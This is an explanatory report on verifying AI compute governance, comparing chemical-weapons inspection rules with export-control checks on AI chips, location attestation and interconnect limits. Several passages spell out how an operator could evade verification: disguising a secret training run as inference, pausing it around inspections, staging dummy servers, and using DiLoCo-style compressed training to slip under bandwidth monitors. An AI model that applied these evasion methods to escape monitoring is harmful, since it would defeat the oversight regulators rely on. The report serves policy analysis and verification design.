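Chemical companies have secrets that have nothing to do with weapons, such as the catalyst that makes a process profitable. *Managed access* means inspection under agreed limits that protect these secrets but still let inspectors check what they need to. Its rules are in the part of the Convention on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice, but some of them also apply to routine visits. These rules govern access to areas outside the declared plant at a Schedule 2 site that has no facility agreement.

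Under the rules the OPCW publishes, the inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment with a shroud and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the result does not reveal the recipe for a legal product. If the site has many sensitive buildings, the state may ask the inspectors to choose a set number at random and inspect only those.

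In return, the state has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation. For example, it might lift one side of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

### Choosing which sites to visit

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect mainly by risk. It must vary the timing so that a company cannot predict exactly when inspectors will come. No site may receive more than two routine inspections in a calendar year.

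OPCW chooses which Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants to inspect at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. The Convention limits each state to three of these inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in the two groups, up to a maximum of 20. The last column of the table shows the average gap between visits if OPCW used the full allowance and spread it evenly.

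| Declared sites in the country | Most inspections a year | Average gap between visits to one site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 20 months |
| 60 | 6 | 10 years |
| 340 | 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 years |

The cap spares countries with large chemical industries a very large number of inspections, but as a result, a site there is likely to receive far fewer visits than a similar site in a small country.

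The OPCW relies on states for its list of sites, and many send their declarations late. For activities in 2024, it eventually received declarations from 90 states with something to declare and 11 with nothing to declare. Of the 90, 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Kuwait's declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, a day before the next year's was due. For activities in 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline.

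The more dangerous industrial chemicals are concentrated in fewer countries. On the 2026 lists, 32 states have Schedule 2 sites and 26 have Schedule 3 sites, and many states are on both lists.

### Where the checks are thin

The exemption for small laboratories leaves a gap by design. Ten laboratories can each make 90 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year, 900 grams in total, without having to declare any of it. Their output still counts towards the national limit of one tonne, and the state must still ensure that the purpose is legal, but OPCW has no routine way to check the amount or the purpose. The drafters presumably thought it impractical to inspect every university that handles a few milligrams of toxin.

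Coverage of ordinary organic chemical plants is weak for reasons besides the cap on visits. A state only has to declare a site's main activities, the approximate number of plants and a rough range of output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It does not have to name each chemical. An inspector cannot draw up a mass balance from that, and the treaty does not require one, because these visits mainly check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

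These are also often the plants that can switch products fastest. A *multipurpose plant* might make a pesticide ingredient in spring and a drug ingredient in autumn with the same vessels and pipes. The state gets at least five days' notice of an inspection, so the company could finish or abandon an illegal batch and clean the equipment before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then stay for at most 24 hours. Traces may survive the cleaning, but sampling is only optional at these plants under the Convention, while it is a standard part of inspections at Schedule 2 sites. How easily a Schedule 2 plant could be converted is also one of the official reasons for inspecting it more often.

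The lists also lag behind chemistry. Schedule 1 did not include Novichok-type nerve agents until June 2020, two years after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Using such a chemical as a weapon had always been illegal, but the OPCW's routine checks focus on listed chemicals.

A state can also lie in its declarations. The OPCW (2025) has "no doubt" that Syria's former authorities tried to mislead it about the extent of their chemical weapons programme.

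### What carries over to chips

A rule on AI hardware could copy much of the Convention's declaration system. The Convention requires separate figures for a plant's capacity and its actual output. For a data centre, these would be its aggregate TPP and the FLOP it performed during the year. The Convention also requires a forecast before the year begins and a report afterwards. Under a similar rule, an operator that had forecast a year of inference would have to report a new training run before starting it. If it did not, discovery of the run would show that its declaration was false.

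Facility agreements would suit data centres well. The operator and the verifier could settle in advance which logs an inspector may read, which rooms are off limits and how to connect the inspector's instruments. Agreeing on these details could take longer than at a chemical plant, where it takes up to 90 days even though inspectors know what they are looking for.

The rules for former weapons factories might be useful too. The convention allowed some states to convert these factories to peaceful production if they destroyed the specialised equipment. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access to the factory at any time, and the state reports on its activities every year. If an operator stops training large models in a data centre and claims an exemption for inference, the data centre could face a similar period of closer inspection. But it may have no specialised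 equipment to destroy, because the chips that trained the models can also run them.

Only some managed-access measures would work at a data centre. An inspector could choose server racks at random, much as OPCW inspectors choose buildings, and an instrument could report whether a forbidden run had taken place without revealing the model's weights. But some of the Convention's standard protections would defeat the purpose of the inspection. One lets a company log off its computers, which leaves an inspector at a chemical plant able to examine the pipes but would keep an inspector at a data centre from checking the computers themselves.

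The mass balance is harder to copy. The hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has nearly 88 million chip-hours in a year, and its operator could draw up an account in the same form as the factory's:

| | Chemical plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Feedstock, which has invoices and weight | Chip-hours, which follow from the number of chips |
| What goes out | Products, which buyers can confirm receiving | Answers to customers, which some customers may be able to confirm |
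| What is left over | Stock in tanks, which an inspector can measure | Nothing, because unused chip-hours cannot be stored |
| Traces of other work | Residue in pipes and waste | Logs and saved files, if the operator kept them |

If the operator records the forbidden training run's chip-hours, about 7 million, as customer inference, the total is still 88 million. The electricity bill alone would not reveal the false entry, because training and inference both use power. The finished model might be evidence, but the operator can copy it to another site and delete the original. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, unlike stealing 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which leaves a tank 3 tonnes short.

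This also means that a visit reveals less about past activity at a data centre than at a chemical plant. A chemical inspector visiting in December can learn something about July from the stocks, the residue and other companies' invoices, while an inspector at a data centre mostly sees what the chips are doing that day. Under the Schedule 2 rules, the operator would normally face at most two four-day visits a year. With 48 hours' notice, it could save the half-trained model, switch the 4,000 chips back to serving customers, and resume the training after the inspectors left.

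To account for how its chips were used, a data centre would therefore need records made while they were running, in a form the operator could not secretly change later. A chemical plant's records matter too, but an inspector who distrusts them can still measure what is in the tanks.

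## How export authorities check chips after delivery

The *end-use check* is the closest thing AI chips now have to an OPCW inspection. In these checks, the US government verifies that an exported item is going, or has gone, to the stated user for the stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes them on many kinds of controlled goods. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 were *post-shipment verifications*, which take place after delivery.

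A US officer checking chips abroad usually depends on the host government and the buyer for access, unlike OPCW inspectors, who have a right to enter a plant under a treaty that the country's government has joined.

### From a shipping record to a visit

Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) begin a check by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), which deals with Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. BIS's annual targeting strategy gives priority to emerging technologies and to goods with both civilian and military uses. The specialists can pick exports whether or not they needed a licence, so chips shipped under an exemption can also be checked on site.

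Before deciding on a licence, BIS can make a *pre-licence check* to find out whether the buyer is genuine. It made 54 of these checks in fiscal year 2025 and processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly one check for every 560 applications. Exempt shipments skip this stage because nobody applies for a licence, so a post-shipment visit may be the first time an official looks at the buyer.

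Before a post-shipment visit, the specialist tries to get the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill, the invoice, and a description or photographs of the goods from the exporter. An exempt shipment has no licence, so the officer has no licence conditions to compare with what they find. The specialist also tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, which may give the buyer time to prepare.

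An *export control officer*, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, then goes to see the goods and must confirm that the buyer can account for them and is using them as intended. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 such officers, and special agents based in the United States travelled to countries that no officer covered. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in those two years. If the officers made 88 per cent of them, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 a year, or about one every two working days, including travel and writing the report. By comparison, an OPCW team can spend four days at a single Schedule 2 plant.

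### The three ratings

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | What it means | What the specialist must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of unauthorised use, diversion to another user or place, or another violation | Put the parties on BIS's watch list and open an investigative lead |
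| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the buyer | Put the parties on the watch list and consider nominating them for the Unverified List |

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. Companies on the watch list receive closer screening if they appear in a later licence application. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm, so that exporters treat them with more suspicion.

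Both lists mainly affect what a company can buy next. A listed data centre can keep running the chips it already has, unless the investigation leads to stronger action.

### What happened to 642 checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The auditors examined all 642 in BIS's case system to see whether BIS had finished them on time and followed up on bad results.

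| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| **Total** | **9,349,553** | **642** | **14,600** |

The ratio in the last column is based on 9.3 million exports of every kind, and most US exports fall outside BIS's control. BIS made this point in its reply to the May audit, adding that farm exports, for instance, do not call for a national-security visit. BIS also selects visits by risk. The ratio could be tiny whether BIS visited every AI chip shipment in these years or none of them. Measuring how well BIS covers chips would require the number of chip shipments and the number of visits to them, and the audit gives neither.

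The number of checks rose almost fourfold in fiscal year 2023. Shortly after that year began, BIS issued a rule making clear that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent checks, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* describes. The rule may have improved access, but the auditors do not explain the rise.

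Of the 642 checks BIS had itself approved, 99 were still open in its system. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of these. The other 76 were past BIS's deadlines, although BIS had made most of those visits. After receiving the officer's results, a specialist has 10 days to submit a favourable rating and 5 days to submit either of the other two ratings. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

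The delays affected enforcement. In five cases the specialists had not opened an investigative lead, and in 13 they had not put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list. BIS's managers learned of the 99 open checks from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to look up each check separately to see whether it is overdue.

The 23 missed visits were for goods worth about $1.75 million in total. The public version of the audit redacts what the goods were, but at an average of $76,000 per check, they cannot have included a large shipment of AI servers. The failure still matters for chips because the same office and case system handle chip checks.

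BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations on supervision but disagreed that its enforcement had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are still the main way BIS verifies that buyers have not diverted exported goods.

### What the files on Russia and Belarus contained

The May audit looked more closely at how BIS chooses its checks and what evidence it keeps. BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to Russia and Belarus, so its specialists look for shipments to other countries that might be sent on to Russia or Belarus. AI chips pose a similar problem when a buyer in Southeast Asia may be acting for someone in China.

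Of the 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined all 132 unfavourable or unverified checks and 25 of the favourable ones.

In its reply, BIS cited the nearly 20 per cent of checks with bad results as evidence that the checks work. They do seem to find problems, but BIS chose these shipments because they looked suspicious, so the figure can't show how common diversion is. Officers were also more than twice as likely to be unable to complete a check as to find signs of a violation.

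The specialists differed in how they chose shipments to check. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. They worked largely by hand, with spreadsheets and millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". A delay of years would be serious for chips, because a smuggler can move a server out of the country within days of delivery.

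For 111 of the 157 checks, the case system did not contain the shipping records or the evidence from the visit. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find any, not even the trip report. Supervisors therefore sometimes decided on a rating without seeing the supporting photographs or invoices.

Follow-up was also slow. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks led to no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a timely entry on the watch list, and 15 led to no entry at all. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS put eight of the 94 on the Unverified List. It left off one company that the officer had recommended listing. That company had not answered BIS's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be based.

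The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS declined, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The worry is reasonable given how many visits each officer already makes, but the refusal leaves BIS without a target based on risk. The auditors also found that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

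Staffing is part of the explanation. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but it last carried out bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Congress has since funded more export control officers. Other departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions they had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS said these conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. If BIS removes a condition on how chips may be used, the officer who later visits cannot check their use against it.

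### The conditions for H200-class chips

In January 2026, BIS set conditions under which it will consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China or Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips need a licence, so they are not exempt hardware, but the conditions show what BIS requires when it permits some users and excludes others.

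| Condition | What it can tell a verifier after delivery |
|---|---|
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | What kind of chip should be in the building |
| Shipments to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of the computing power that US customers have received in the same product | Nothing |
| The exporter describes the buyer's physical security | How hard it should be to remove the chips |
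| The buyer screens its customers | How the buyer is supposed to keep out excluded users |
| The exporter lists the intended remote users with ties to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Which of these users the operator expected when the exporter applied |
| The exporter confirms that there will be no military use and that the buyer will restrict who gets models trained on the chips | What use would break the terms |

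The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It measures the chips' speed, memory and links to other chips before they leave the country. The test stops an exporter from shipping a faster chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't cover what happens to the chips after export. The limit on quantity protects the supply of chips to American customers and doesn't govern how the buyer uses the exported chips.

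The customer conditions cover use after delivery. Suppose the exporter's list names 40 Chinese companies that will rent the chips, and an officer later finds 43 in the operator's accounts. The operator would then have to explain the three extra customers. They may be legitimate, since BIS asks for the list with the application and the rule sets no timetable for updating it, though an individual licence could require updates.

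The list identifies users but does not limit them to inference. A listed company may train a model on the chips as long as it is not a military user or otherwise barred. If a buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's agreement, share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not disclosed in the licence. The exporter must also verify that barred users will not get remote access to those models.

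The buyer could break the promise about weights by copying a file, and counting the hardware would not reveal this. BIS says it will routinely confirm that relevant parts of the exporter's statements are accurate, using any method it considers appropriate. To check customer screening, it could test whether the operator would reject an application from a barred company. An officer checking the promise about weights would need to know which models customers had trained and where the files had gone.

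### Validated data centres, 2024 to 2026

For two years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had a scheme that attached duties to a data centre instead of to a single shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme to data centres in specified countries from October 2024. BIS would vet a data centre once, and US exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation without applying for a licence each time. The host country's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In return for easier supply, operators accepted regular reporting and on-site reviews by US officials.

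In January 2025, BIS split its validated end-user programme in two, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A *universal* validated end-user, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could build data centres around the world under one authorisation, while a *national* one could build them only in specified places. Neither could build in countries under a US arms embargo.

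BIS's arrangement for validated data centres resembled the OPCW's facility agreements. A review could cover the whole site, whereas an ordinary end-use check concerns one export transaction, and the buyer's next delivery may come through a different supplier with a separate file. The operator also had a continuing reason to cooperate, because it would lose its fast supply of new chips if BIS withdrew the approval.

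The November 2026 rule removed the programme, along with other measures, according to Holland & Knight. Advance approval still exists in a narrower form for the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain entities that the US government has already approved.

### An inspection of dummy servers

A criminal case made public in March 2026 shows how someone can prepare for a check that relies on labels. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. Everything in it was an allegation at that stage.

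According to prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. The defendants and their partners allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, diverting at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers after the real ones had left for China. The defendants later allegedly put some of the same replicas, with matching labels and serial-number stickers, in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department describes this second staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

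One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the inspection took place in December 2025 and that, according to the indictment, he made false statements to the Commerce officer. Another defendant, a co-founder of the manufacturer, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The manufacturer is not a defendant, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

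Counting boxes and reading stickers confirms only that the expected number of labels is present. If the allegations are true, an inspector who had plugged in a few randomly chosen servers and tried to read the chips' identifiers would have found that the servers did not work.

The claim that the servers were in storage might also have prompted questions. Data centre operators buy expensive chips to run them, so servers still boxed in a warehouse months after delivery need an explanation, such as a construction delay or a building without power.

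### Confirming presence between visits

A second visit may come a year or more after the first, or not at all. Inventories, seals and location checks can show whether the chips have stayed in place in the meantime, and a verifier could combine them.

**Serial-number inventories.** The manufacturer has a list of the serial numbers of the chips it has sold. An operator can report the serial numbers at its site every month, and the verifier can compare them with that list. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips reports only 9,960 numbers in March. The missing 40 chips may have failed and gone back for repair, and the manufacturer should then have a record of receiving them. If it doesn't, the operator has to say where they are.

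A list of serial numbers typed by the operator is weak evidence, because the operator can copy them from the invoices. Having software read each number from the chip is more reliable. A form of attestation is better still: the chip signs its answer with a secret key that the manufacturer installed and the operator cannot read. This would expose dummy servers with serial-number stickers, because they have no key.

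A verifier can close a server or rack with a numbered seal that breaks or visibly changes when someone opens it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the hardware inside is probably the same. Seals work well for chips in storage but are a nuisance in a working data centre, where technicians regularly have to replace faulty parts. The operator would have to record each broken seal with the reason and the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and the verifier would have to decide how many such entries are plausible.

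**Location attestation.** A chip can also help to show roughly where it is by answering a signed, timed challenge:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip could not have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal travels both ways, so if a reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. The real distance is normally shorter because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign.

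Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a trusted server in Singapore receives the chip's answer 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The southernmost part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

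A slow answer to a location challenge does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may have been busy or the signal may have been routed through another country. A verifier would repeat the challenge many times, keep the fastest answer and use servers in several places. The area in which the chip could be located can still be hundreds of kilometres wide, which may be precise enough to rule out a country but will not identify a building.

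Scher and Thiergart's warning about stolen keys applies here. Someone who extracts a chip's key can have another computer in Johor answer as that chip while the chip itself is used elsewhere. Without the key, that computer would have to relay the questions to the real chip, which would increase the delay.

A chip also needs power and a connection to respond. The servers in the criminal case were supposedly in storage, so the buyer would have had an innocent explanation if they didn't respond. A rule that relies on location attestation must therefore specify how long a chip may go without responding and what the operator must do after that, such as turning on a random sample of chips while an inspector watches.

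The January 2026 rule does not require location attestation, but the *Chip Security Act*, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that controlled chips have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be.

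Manufacturers can offer such checks without a law requiring them. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. An honest operator might install it to reassure a supplier or a regulator, but one who plans to move chips to another country has good reason to decline, unless a licence or an exemption requires it.

### What an officer can find out on the day

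At the hypothetical site, an export control officer makes the December visit months after the secret training run. The operator has agreed to a thorough check, and the officer has brought the invoices and the manufacturer's list of serial numbers.

The officer can confirm that the chips are present by opening and switching on a random sample of servers and checking that they match the list. Signed chip identities would make substitution much harder. A full electronic inventory could cover the rest of the site within the day.

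The officer can learn a good deal about custody, meaning who controls the chips, by checking whether the lease, electricity bills, staff employment contracts and administrator accounts all point to the same company. The administrator accounts matter because whoever can assign jobs to the chips controls them, even if someone else owns the building.

The officer can also check the stated user against contracts, invoices and payments. If the operator serves 30 customers, the officer can call several of them and ask what they rent. The records can go back to July because banks and customers keep copies that the operator cannot alter.

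The training run left no such outside records, so the officer has only the operator's own logs to show what the chips ran in July. If a record exists of the heavy traffic between chips that summer and the officer asks about it, the operator can say it was testing the network.

The officer would probably rate the check favourable, although BIS defines that rating to mean that the buyer is using the goods in full compliance. An officer who required independent evidence of the workload before the visit would have to rate almost every data centre unverified.

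## Limiting the links between chips so that large training is impractical

The operator's logs for July would matter less if the site's hardware had been unable to carry out a large training run. Several researchers have proposed limiting hardware in this way by slowing parts of the *interconnect*, the data links between chips or servers. Chips would be grouped into small pods, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link from the pod to anything else. A pod could still answer customers, because it can hold a whole model and the slow link would only have to carry questions and answers, which are short pieces of text. A large training run needs many pods that keep exchanging gradients, and the slow links would delay every exchange.

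Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a design in which each chip is authorised in advance to connect only with the other chips in its pod, and stops working if it detects tampering. The paper also describes a more flexible version, in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that each chip may exchange data with. Both versions need security functions in the chips or the network equipment, and the paper leaves open which component should enforce the limit. A network card, for instance, only has information about the devices directly connected to it, so it cannot detect the size of the whole cluster.

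Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. They would put the limit in the network equipment between pods, with a physical switch that allows about 400 gigabits per second for normal work and 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) for exempt inference. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing the operator's code, data or model. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years.

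### Gradients against tokens

The proposal depends on gradients being far larger than text. A model with 70 billion weights has one gradient per weight, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each, a full set is 140 gigabytes. Sending one set takes 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours, over a 100 Mbit/s link, and 13 days at 1 Mbit/s. In ordinary training, every pod sends and receives a set of gradients at every step. If a step would otherwise take 10 seconds, the 100 Mbit/s link makes training about 1,100 times slower.

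A server that handles 10,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, needs only 0.32 Mbit/s for the same model. Four bytes is more than necessary, since 17 bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000.

These figures assume that nobody compresses the gradients, that the link carries nothing else, and that it can send and receive at full speed at once. They also assume that each pod holds the whole model. Splitting the model's layers across pods would avoid sending gradients for every weight, but the pods would have to send each other long lists of intermediate numbers for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods arranged this way would process 12.5 tokens a second at 1 Mbit/s. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave them about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B.

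Scher and Thiergart estimate that ordinary training of that model, which has 405 billion weights, produces 131 GB per second of traffic for each pod of 128 H100s, while inference produces 85 kilobytes (KB) per second. Training traffic is therefore about 1.5 million times inference traffic. They propose a limit near the bottom of this range because they expect cheats to use training methods that communicate much less.

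### The experiments of 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (July 2026) published tests on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher supervised the project for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The tests used only two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link.

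In one experiment, training two small language models across two servers produced average traffic of 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. Text inference with a 70-billion-weight model used about 10 KB per second. Image generation came closest to the training traffic, peaking at about 700 KB per second when producing one image every two seconds. Video generation needed less because the chips spend so long computing each clip.

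Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then exchange the total change in their weights, combine the changes and continue from the result. Exchanging every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes (MB) per second. It raises an alarm when traffic stays above 1 MB per second or exceeds 2 GB in an hour.

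Detecting the spikes is easier than stopping the training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard limit of 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s) would keep a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time. They give a hundredfold slowdown as an example but report no measurement. Their traffic totals allow a rough estimate. The ordinary run moved 10 TB at 2 GB per second, which took a little under an hour and a half. Moving the same data at 1 MB per second would take nearly four months. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours, so that run would be only about 20 times slower.

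Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in their prototype. The monitoring software ran on the machines it monitored, which makes it "trivially spoofable" by the operator, and it took a reading only every 15 seconds. The prototype used four chips, which poorly represent a production cluster, where a single copy of a model may occupy dozens. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of weights and so requires sending much less data. The limit also would not stop anyone from training a small model, or adjusting a finished one, inside a single pod.

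### Training methods that communicate less

Methods based on DiLoCo have improved quickly. The best test of the gap is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and sent an update every 30 steps. The update contained only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each. Changes too small to send were saved and added to the next round. Including 12 bits to record each change's position, an update was about 2 GB, less than 1/146 the size of a full update at 32-bit precision.

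The model was about as good as older ones trained in a single data centre. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models had different training data. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the 10²⁵ in the hypothetical rule.

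The hypothetical operator has 4,000 H100s in 31 limited pods of 128 and tries to train a model with 100 billion weights across them. With fast links, a step takes 6 seconds and the run takes 72 days. The table shows how many times longer the run would take with slow links, assuming that the chips keep computing while updates travel. It also assumes, as Scher and Thiergart do, that a central server whose links are not limited combines the updates, so each pod sends and receives only one per exchange.

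| Training method | 100 Mbit/s | 8 Mbit/s (1 MB/s) | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients at every step | 2,700 | 33,000 | 270,000 |
| Full-size updates every 500 steps | 5 | 67 | 530 |
| Covenant-style compression, every 30 steps | 1.2 | 15 | 120 |
| Covenant-style compression, every 500 steps | No delay | No delay | 7 |

A limit of 100 Mbit/s is too high to make large training impractical. Exchanging compressed updates every 30 steps would lengthen a 72-day training run to about 88 days. At 1 Mbit/s, the same run would take 24 years with this method.

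The bottom row is speculative because it combines results from two different experiments. According to Scher and Thiergart, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training while leaving 500 steps between exchanges, but their model had only 150 million weights. At 1.1 billion weights, another team found that performance slipped slightly with 125 steps between exchanges and more with 500. Heavy compression might increase this loss. Still, Scher and Thiergart expect the savings from rarer exchanges and from compression to multiply. If they do, a limit of 1 MB per second would not slow the run at all, and a limit of 1 Mbit/s would stretch it to about 17 months, which a patient cheat might accept.

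Developers also have commercial reasons to improve these methods. A Google team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses chip failures, which can halt an ordinary run. In its method, groups of chips train at their own pace and exchange pieces of the model in the background through a central program. The program combines whatever has arrived and leaves out groups that are late. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. A verifier who interrupts one pod may therefore not interrupt the run. Sending the model in pieces, which Google's method takes from an earlier version of DiLoCo, also removes the tall spikes that exposed the MIRI team's cheat. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all groups agree exactly after each exchange, and reports training results that range from comparable to DiLoCo's to closely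 matching them.

### Inference that needs more than a trickle

Legitimate inference needs some bandwidth, which restricts how far the limit can be lowered. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 KB per second for a pod is about 0.7 Mbit/s, close to their limit of 1 Mbit/s. Image generation in the MIRI team's tests peaked at 5.6 Mbit/s, which is within that team's limit of 8 Mbit/s but above Scher and Thiergart's. Under the 1 Mbit/s limit, the operator would have to compress the images, wait longer for them, or generate them in separate pods under closer supervision.

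Faster chips need a higher bandwidth limit to serve text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 recent chips serving text could need 1.4 MB per second, which is more than their proposed limit. The training method in the table's bottom row needs about 0.9 MB per second. If that method works, traffic volume alone might no longer distinguish training from inference. The comparison is rough, since faster chips would also finish their 500 training steps sooner, and text can be compressed.

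Long documents cause another difficulty because a model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a conversation, known as the *key-value cache*. For a model with Covenant-72B's dimensions, the cache takes about 330 KB per token at 16-bit precision, compared with 4 bytes for the token itself. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore fills 33 GB. Some operators process prompts on one group of chips, then move the cache to another group that generates the answers. Moving 33 GB at 1 Mbit/s would take three days, so both groups would have to be in the same pod.

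There is therefore a limit to how small pods can be. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, argues that long inputs force operators to split a model over many chips, mainly because reading the prompt takes so much computing, but also because the cache takes up memory. His company, Lightmatter, sells optical links and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cache arithmetic also supports it.

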